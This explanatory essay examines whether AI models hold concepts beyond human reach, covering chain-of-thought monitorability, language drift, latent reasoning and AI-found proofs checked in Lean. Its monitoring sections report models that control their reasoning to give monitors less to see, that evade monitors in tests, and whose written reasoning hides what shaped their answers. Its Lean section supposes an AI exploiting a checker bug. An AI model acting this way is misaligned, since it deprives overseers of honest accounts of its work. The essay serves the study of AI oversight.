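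J-space takes up only a specific part of a model's activity, so much of the model's processing can't affect what it reports. The rest need not involve concepts beyond human reach. People can't report most of what their brains do when they keep their balance, but physiologists can describe much of it in ordinary scientific terms. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point about familiar facts that a model represents but does not mention, which people would understand once better access revealed them. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in distinctions that would remain unexplained even if researchers had complete access to the model and it tried to report everything relevant.

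### Searching without a human label

Pierucci and colleagues argue that most research on language models could hardly have found such a distinction, because it starts with concepts people already have. One common tool is the probe, a small program that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. To train a probe for truth, for example, researchers need statements already sorted into true and false. Other methods start from a fixed list of visual concepts, such as textures and colours, or from a written description of a personality trait. Some methods need no labels, but researchers still tend to judge them by whether the patterns they find have sensible human names.

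Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts in them. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of extraterrestrials in such a vast universe. Researchers may keep finding familiar concepts because their methods are designed to find them.

This is a good reason not to treat the lack of strange discoveries as evidence that machines have no strange concepts, but it doesn't show that they have any. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect language models to share many human concepts, because the models learn mostly from human writing. AlphaZero learned without human writing, and McGrath and colleagues still found many human concepts in it. Some of the overlap therefore probably reflects the task itself, and not only researchers' methods.

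To correct the bias, Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers leave asking what a pattern means until last. Researchers would first find a pattern of activity that recurs reliably across different prompts and datasets, then change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 with a pattern that people can interpret, a direction in language models' activations that is linked to refusing requests. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more.

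An intervention like this needs controls, because any large disturbance to a network may change what it does. Suppose that strengthening an unexplained pattern raises a model's refusal rate from 10% to 40%. If disturbances of the same size in random directions raise it to 38% on average, hardly any of the change is due to the pattern. If they raise it only to 12%, the pattern probably has an effect of its own. Pierucci and colleagues also recommend checking that the intervention has not simply made the model's writing less fluent. Researchers who remove a pattern must decide what to replace it with, since setting the activations to zero may create a state that never normally occurs.

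Researchers should then repeat the test on new data, using a procedure fixed in advance. If they test 10,000 meaningless patterns and accept any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, they will make about 500 false discoveries. To weigh the evidence, Pierucci and colleagues suggest comparing how probable the results are if the pattern has a specific effect with how probable they are if only general disturbance is at work. Results that are 20 times as probable in the first case favour a specific effect by a factor of 20.

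Researchers would wait until after this to ask what the pattern means. Pierucci and colleagues would count it as a candidate xeno-representation if its location and effects stay stable but every attempt to interpret it gives a weak or inconsistent answer. Researchers could still study it without a translation by mapping which other patterns it resembles and which inputs activate it.

Pierucci and colleagues propose a research programme, and the xeno-representations they describe are hypothetical. In one example, a pattern in a model is active for a deceptive promise, music that leads the listener to expect an ending and then avoids it, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. People would probably say that all of these overturn an expectation. Pierucci and colleagues imagine that the pattern represents something more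 precise, which "overturned expectation" only approximates.

In another, researchers gradually shift a model's activity from its representation of love towards its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. There is always a halfway point, just as there is always a number halfway between two telephone numbers. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the point has no significance unless the model uses it systematically.

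### Noise, mixtures and missing descriptions

A pattern that nobody can explain may have no meaning, because the tools researchers use to divide up a network's activity can create patterns of their own. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which Menon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, one such tool. Some of the resulting features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network did, and the results depended heavily on how they trained the tool. Researchers should be even more careful with features that don't look meaningful, since even those that do may have little effect on the network.

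An unexplained pattern may also be a mixture of ordinary concepts. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. A pattern that is active for both tax law and tropical fish may combine two unrelated features that a better tool could separate, rather than represent a connection that no human has noticed.

The protocol's controls are good at ruling out noise, because a meaningless pattern is unlikely to have the same specific effect repeatedly. They are less good at ruling out mixtures of unrelated concepts, because strengthening a pattern that combines, say, tax law and tropical fish would reliably make a model write more about both. Researchers can try to split such a pattern into simpler parts, but if they fail, it may be because their tools aren't good enough.

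A pattern with a clear effect may also have an ordinary interpretation that nobody has found yet, as Pierucci and colleagues accept. Their first hypothetical example, the "echoid", makes distant words in a text more likely to share a particular letter. They admit that people could describe an echoid completely once they had found it. But they define a xeno-representation as one for which people have no adequate concept, so an echoid would not seem to be one.

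"People have no adequate concept" can mean that they don't have one now or that they could never acquire one. AlphaZero's ideas about chess may have been xeno-representations in the first, weaker sense until grandmasters began to learn them. A pattern that passes every step of the protocol would also be a xeno-representation in that sense. The protocol can't establish that people could never acquire the concept, because failed attempts to interpret a pattern show only that the available methods didn't work.

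Teaching would be a better test. Researchers could show people hundreds of examples that activate a pattern and hundreds that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. Anyone who sorted them accurately would have learned the distinction, even without a word for it, unless they were relying on some other clue that happened to go with the pattern. To rule that out, the researchers would also need examples in which the usual clues were missing. If people still failed after months of practice, while other networks learned the same distinction quickly, that would be evidence of a human limit. Even then, a better teaching method or new notation might succeed, as mathematical notation did for curved space-time.

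## Following machine reasoning that is no longer written for people

AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves, so Schut and colleagues had to extract its concepts from its activations. Language models seem easier to follow because they usually write out their working on hard problems, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader can see which approaches the model tried, where it changed course and sometimes what it was about to do. But models may start writing in ways that people can't follow, and even a clear chain of thought may not show what led to the answer.

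### Why people can read it

Chains of thought are readable mainly because language models learn to write from human text. The design of the models also helps. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) explains that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have to write down their reasoning on difficult tasks. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers allow, the model must write down an intermediate result and read it back. A person who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper also writes down partial results, which anyone can then read.

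In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations proposed overseeing AI systems by reading their chains of thought for signs that a system intends to misbehave. They admitted that this would miss some misbehaviour, and their subtitle calls the opportunity "fragile". That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring chains of thought can work far better than watching only a model's actions and answers.

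### Training that ignores the wording

After training a model on human text, developers often train it further on problems with known answers. The model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the wording of its reasoning matters only if it affects the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this training allows a model's language to drift any distance from human language. The drift is limited when a model instead learns to imitate a fixed collection of written solutions.

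They define drift using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

drift = average over prompts x of D( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

Here z is the chain of thought and y is the answer. P gives the probability that people would write each combination of the two, and π gives the probability that the model would. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and large if the model almost never writes things that people often write.

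Sullivan and Koller also prove that whatever limit developers set on drift, some looser limit would allow a higher average reward. They conclude that developers can't keep chains of thought readable without giving up some performance. This doesn't follow, because their measure of drift counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. If people get a sum right 90% of the time, and a model writes the same working but gets it right 99% of the time, the model's drift is about 0.14. If the model improves to 99.99%, its drift rises to about 0.60, although its working is as readable as before.

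Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that copied how people reason would have to give correct answers after bad reasoning, so its words would no longer mean what they used to. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English that people could follow, even if they would rarely have thought of it. That would also count as drift, because the definition compares the model's writing with what people would write, not with what they can read.

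The experimental evidence is more worrying. Sullivan and Koller found that drift arose when a model had to learn reasoning that it could not already produce. Training runs that started from the same model and used the same data developed different habits of language. Sullivan and Koller also cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made its text easier to read but reduced its performance.

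Drift can be mild. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a more extreme example in GPT-5's reasoning, a passage that includes the line "Ear illusions" among scraps of punctuation.

### Whether the gibberish helps

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers regularly score the legibility of a model's reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores after researchers had calibrated it against human ratings. The scores would not depend on whether the reasoning was correct.

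An experiment with DeepSeek's R1 shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. In 2025 a researcher who posts as Jozdien gave R1 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o score how illegible its reasoning was. Many of the chains of thought were gibberish. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but had a different company run the model.

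| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Chains scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The other answers were partly correct. On the questions where the original chains averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the repeat. Much of the gibberish therefore probably came from a fault in how Targon ran R1, and the model did better without it.

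Jozdien largely accepted this, but pointed out that illegible reasoning might still help a model, even if legible reasoning would help it more. The original paper had reported that reasoning models did considerably worse without their illegible passages. It had also found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness across 100 samples for each of 100 questions. Nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish from Targon didn't help R1 at all, but did not test this.

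Other studies' results may differ because they examined models at different stages of training. A comment on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that models may first produce gibberish without using it, and later learn to use it because nothing in their training discourages it.

Leading models also differ in how legible their reasoning is. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible but harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. In a report on misbehaviour by its agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original chains of thought, presumably because readers could not have followed the originals. These are the developers' own accounts, and Davies and Bearman note that the developers define and measure legibility differently.

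### Reasoning in vectors

A model could also reason without writing words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method called Coconut. Normally, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a vector, uses it to choose a word, and takes that word as its next input. This loses most of the information in the vector. In Coconut, the model takes the vector itself as its next input.

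Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, on written solutions to logic puzzles. They then replaced the first written step with a vector, then the first two steps, and so on. They scored only the text that came after the vectors, so the training did not push a vector to match the sentence it replaced.

To solve the puzzles, the model had to find a path through statements about which categories belong to which others. A version of GPT-2 that wrote out every step often invented links or arrived at the wrong category. Coconut became more accurate as vectors replaced more of the steps. When Hao and colleagues made it switch back to words partway through, they found that one vector could keep several next steps open. If the puzzle says that Tom is a cat and a pet, a vector can follow both facts at once, while a written step has to start with one of them.

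Nobody can read such a vector as a sentence, but the reasoning isn't alien. People also keep several options open and could follow every link in these puzzles. A later method, CODI, stays closer to words by training the model to match, at certain steps, the internal activity of a model that writes out its reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies both methods in models with up to four billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than in the leading commercial models.

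According to Davies and Bearman, nobody has confirmed that any leading model reasons entirely in vectors. Press reports say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes each word, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, treats the design as fact but says that some people have read too much into it.

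### Why OpenAI relies less on written reasoning

In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist calls reading chains of thought the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its training has made models behave well. Much of a model's ability comes from its written reasoning. If developers reward only results, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid any pressure to make the text look acceptable.

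Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning. They can also do much more without writing any reasoning down.

GPT-6 Astra shows all of these except the first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It stresses that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which researchers told it to try.

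But even without such instructions, Astra's reasoning gave monitors less information. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol read Astra's chains of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. Sol did worse than with its own chains of thought, mostly because Astra's were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, rather than because the text was strange. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

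With written reasoning switched off, Astra could complete far more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that it may be able to do tasks this way that would take a person about ten times as long as those earlier models could manage.

Other apparent evidence that models need less written reasoning is weaker. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely small Qwen3 models were, at each step of their working, to solve a maths problem. When one model used its "thinking" mode, the share of attempts in which success was more likely than not throughout rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model has effectively solved these problems before it starts writing. But their starting estimate is how often the model succeeds when it goes on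 to write out its working, so a high estimate doesn't show that the model could succeed without writing.

Pachocki hopes to improve the monitoring of written reasoning, partly by combining it with monitors that read a network's internal activity. Such monitors might use the same kinds of patterns as J-space and the concept vectors from AlphaZero. He expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can advance.

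### Strange text and strange thoughts

None of this shows that models have thoughts beyond human reach. Odd text may be a private shorthand for something ordinary, as the sentence about owners and merging was. A pharmacist's abbreviations can also baffle a customer, even when they only mean "two tablets, twice a day".

Fluent text, on the other hand, can give a false account of how a model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave superficially coherent arguments each time. Something other than the arguments must have influenced the answers, but a reader who saw only one answer would have had little reason to suspect it. Similarly, in some of OpenAI's tests on health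 questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave a reason that seemed independent of that opinion.

Even when the text is accurate, readers may misjudge which parts matter. Du and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning after each step and had the model finish it 50 times from that point, to see how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and this made no difference to how often it reached that answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance of reaching its original answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

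Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score possible with that data. Training helped a lot with reasoning that led to wrong answers, but much less with reasoning that led to right ones.

### What a reader can test

Readers can learn more from a chain of thought by changing it and seeing what happens. One test is to paraphrase it and have the model answer from the new version. If a model gets 80% of problems right with its own text and 79% with a paraphrase, the exact wording hardly matters. If its score drops to 50%, the original wording may have carried something that the paraphrase lost. That could be a secret code, or it could be a number that a careless paraphrase left out. Researchers should also paraphrase some plainly written chains,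 to see how much damage paraphrasing does by itself.

Truncating the text shows how much the model depends on it. If the model has to answer immediately after the first tenth of its reasoning and still gives the same answer nearly every time, it probably didn't need the rest. Du and colleagues instead let the model write new reasoning after the cut. This shows whether a particular step changed the direction of the reasoning, but not whether the model could have reached its answer without writing the reasoning out.

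A third test is to have another model continue from the text. Suppose the second model solves 40% of the problems alone and 70% when it starts from the first model's gibberish, cut off before the answer. If unrelated gibberish of the same length doesn't help as much, the first model's gibberish must contain something the second model can use. Researchers could then try to identify it, for example by asking the second model to restate the gibberish in plain language and testing whether the restatement helps as much.

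Gibberish that doesn't help the second model may be useless, or it may be a shorthand that only the first model has learned. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs drift in different ways, which makes the second explanation plausible. Even if the text helped several models, it would be evidence of an idea beyond human understanding only if attempts to teach the idea to people had also failed. The same is true of an unexplained pattern in a network.

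Outsiders often can't run these tests on leading commercial models. According to a table in *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic left the reasoning out by default for its Mythos and Fable models. Paraphrasing a summary can't show whether the model relied on the original wording. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders the original text, as several did for a METR assessment. Anyone with suitable computers can run all three tests on open models such as R1 and Qwen3, but given the trouble with R1, they should first check that the model is running properly.

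## Accepting a proof that nobody can follow

Readers can test a chain of thought only indirectly, but a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, even one that nobody can follow. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such a check is enough reason to accept a proof.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. If some map needed five, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries, showed that the smallest map would have to contain one of them, and used a computer to show that it could not contain any. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

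The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what a proof is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a competent person could read through one and check it as a whole.
2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, because the computer's work is part of it.
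3. Mathematicians who accept it rely on evidence that the computer and its program worked correctly, much as a chemist relies on an instrument.
4. So anyone who calls it a proof is using the word in a new sense, which lets experimental evidence into mathematics.

Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives ordinary proofs. Later he only reports that he has verified results whose proofs are too long for anyone else, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. People have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is, but both groups believe the theorem because they trust whoever or whatever checked it.

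Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken had an ordinary proof and a new way of checking it. His view fits the fact that people also make mistakes when they check proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers pile oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees studied the proof for four years and could say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the whole proof by computer, which took until 2014.

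In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the dispute over the four-colour theorem reflected people's wish to understand why the theorem was true as well as to know that it was, and had little to do with whether the proof was correct. He thought the aim of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and he had learned from experience that proofs alone might not do this. Early in his career he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject. He had published his results without managing to pass on the way of thinking behind them.

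### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof largely answers Tymoczko's concern, but not Thurston's. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. *microlean macrolean*, a paper about Lean's checker, explains that each statement corresponds to a type, which specifies a kind of object, and that a proof of the statement is a program that produces an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true" is a program that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns it in the opposite order. If the program returned the pair unchanged, the result would have the wrong type and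 Lean would reject the proof.

People usually write these programs by giving commands called tactics, such as one to simplify an equation, which a large part of Lean expands into a complete proof. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks that proof. De Moura, who created Lean, tells users that they need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

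Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a program written for a single problem, whereas users of a formal proof trust a small program that many other people have examined and used. They still depend on evidence that the program works, as Tymoczko said, but the evidence is much better.

Formal proofs are long because they include everything a human author would leave out as obvious. AxiomMath used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebra and geometry, into Lean. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or about 2,100 lines per page.

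### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had constructed a flow that starts smoothly but blows up under an outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours.

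OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript and Lean code. The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* mostly believed the result because the code had passed Lean's checks, but they learned little from the manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

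In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) doubts that even a clear version of the proof would teach people much about real fluids. The flows in it are extremely complicated and probably unstable, so a small disturbance might prevent the breakdown. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth from all but a few exceptional starting conditions, but neither people nor machines can yet prove that they do.

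In October, a team that included Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that the Lean code and the paper contained different arguments. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) first shows with a simple example how this can happen. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The team gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the false factorisation gives −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had therefore confirmed the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

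They found subtler differences in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The code's version needs the first *m* + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different limits on a quantity involving the fluid's pressure, and prove them by different methods.

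Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But Lean never checked the stronger lemma in the paper, so a mathematician who borrowed that lemma could not rely on Lean's verification.

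OpenAI's next Millennium problem was the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous mathematical basis for a theory that physicists use to describe subatomic particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of it. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until the proof is released, other mathematicians have only OpenAI's word for the result.

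### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, concerns how many primes there are up to a given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for a million. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a claim about where a particular function equals zero.

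On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. In the accompanying note, he says he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he has not mastered much of the mathematics involved. Some of his account of the argument paraphrases a summary by Claude, and he warns that it may make no sense.

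Alpöge released only Lean code, because he thought any written version he could produce would be unreadable. He said he had generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said the figure was a joke. He also called the code "full of garbage", as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports, though he pointed out that it compiled.

The code has about 17.4 million lines. Reading it at five seconds a line, without stopping to think, would take about 24,000 hours, or twelve years of full-time work. At the Stacks Project's rate of 2,100 lines a page, it would correspond to about 8,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

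The day after the release, the Lean community and the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, issued a joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that it was extremely likely to be correct but that no human understood it yet.

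At almost the same time, Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, released a 940-page proof that he had written without AI. According to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026), Masullo said it was incomplete and that Alpöge's announcement had led him to share it anyway. Many specialists preferred to wait before judging Masullo's proof, which they could read but weren't sure was right. The Lean community was sure that the AI-led proof was right, even though nobody could read it.

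The Clay Institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had drawn up the rules "in a pre-AI era". They do not specify whether accepting the result of a computer check counts as accepting the proof.

### What to check

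"Checked in Lean" can mean several things. Kevin Buzzard, who has spent years formalising mathematics, explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean code written by AI is useful evidence only after people have tested it.

People deciding whether to accept a proof they can't follow should check the formal statement first, because a proof can be valid but prove the wrong theorem. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The proof would be trivial, and Lean would accept it. Gaps between the formal statement and the intended theorem are common. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a post by Buzzard, who says that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main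 theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

Alpöge's proof does well on this test. He used the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof. According to the joint statement, reprinted in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), two independent tools compared Mathlib's version with the theorem in his code and found them to be the same.

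Readers next need to check what the proof assumes. An author could "prove" any theorem by adding it as an axiom. Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and every result that uses the unproved statement then depends on that gap. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, explains that a single command lists the axioms behind a theorem. Mathlib uses three standard axioms, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that Alpöge's main theorems used no others.

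A longer list of axioms does not necessarily mean that a proof is bad. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's result that openly assumes three published theorems as axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code passes its checks, but that someone still has to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems.

Even with the right statement and axioms, the kernel could have a bug. Lean has had at least one that could have let a false proof through. Such bugs matter more when an AI writes the proofs. A person is unlikely to make exactly the kind of mistake that a faulty kernel misses, but an AI whose training rewards any proof that Lean accepts might find the bug and exploit it.

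The usual protection is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different languages. If three kernels each had one chance in a thousand of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a billion. But they follow the same logical rules, so a flaw in the rules would affect them all. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof address this with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. All the checkers that had finished accepted his proof, one of them in 28 minutes. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Sutherland also rebuilt the code on an isolated machine and got an identical file of more than 61 billion bytes.

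If there is also a written paper, someone has to compare it with the code. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm could do this reliably for every possible text, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous in ways that are harder to resolve than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't rule out careful readers comparing a particular paper with its code. But they must be able to follow the paper, so this is the one check people can't make on an argument wholly beyond them.

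If a paper has no Lean code, people have to check its proofs by reading them. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and more than half had no Lean code. Three of those have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### Understanding the proof afterwards

A theorem that passes the tests on its statement, axioms and kernels is at least as certain as most theorems in mathematics journals, where a few referees may have read the proof once. Mathematicians can safely use it in their own work. For example, many papers prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and if a proof of the hypothesis passed these tests, those results would no longer depend on an assumption.

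The tests can't show why the theorem is true or give people a method they can apply to other problems. Klainerman gives the example of equations of the fifth degree. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula can solve them using only ordinary arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating the question to the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Galois's theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof.

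Fields medalist Terence Tao calls the insight that usually surrounds a proof its "penumbra". A mathematician who has worked on a problem for months knows which approaches failed and which steps matter. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* quotes Tao as saying that a machine's proof can be entirely correct and lack all of this insight.

People can sometimes extract the main idea from such a proof later. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on it "horribly written", but Superinteressante reports that within a few weeks he had condensed the argument to half a page. That half page is presumably for specialists, who can fill in much of the detail. Even so, the paper was hard to read mainly because of how the AI wrote it, and the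 idea was well within human understanding.

The full Riemann proof has also shrunk. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a more readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Proof-checking software accepted the compact version. Reading it at five seconds a line would take about 106 hours, or less than three working weeks. The original length was a poor measure of how difficult the argument was.

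Its central idea is not especially strange either, as number theorists have long used similar arguments. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set the argument out in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, it constructs mathematical objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot themselves be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 must be zero or negative, so showing that a positive number has both properties produces a contradiction.

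The second version of Rubinstein's guide ran to 265 pages, and a central step still depended on 13 assumptions that it did not prove. Two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation from one remaining estimate, but Holtz says plainly that she does not prove the estimate. Some press reports nevertheless presented her note as the long-awaited readable proof.

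None of this suggests a thought that people could never have. Alpöge himself expects "massive" simplification, and the work so far supports that expectation. Gödel's work on the lengths of proofs leaves open the possibility that some theorems have no short proof from any axioms that people would accept. A proof that stayed unreadable after years of attempts to shorten and explain it would be evidence of such a case, but the proofs of 2026 are far too recent to have been tested in this way.

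A shortage of readers may be a greater obstacle. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on one of Claude's papers after two hours because it was too complicated. Klainerman warns that AI can now write papers much faster than mathematicians can check and understand them. Hugo Duminil-Copin has said that OpenAI's October release "annihilated" his field. If researchers leave fields like his, as they left foliations after Thurston's early theorems, there may be nobody to explain proofs that people could have understood.

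## Judging claims that cannot be checked mechanically

The proof checker Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians have stated the hypothesis exactly in a formal language. Nobody can do the same for the claim that a drug will still be safe after thirty years, that a tax will reduce poverty, or that a theory of consciousness is true. If a machine makes such a claim for reasons people can't follow, they need another way to decide whether to believe it.

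People already face a milder version of this problem when two doctors disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts when she can't assess their reasons.

### Goldman's problem

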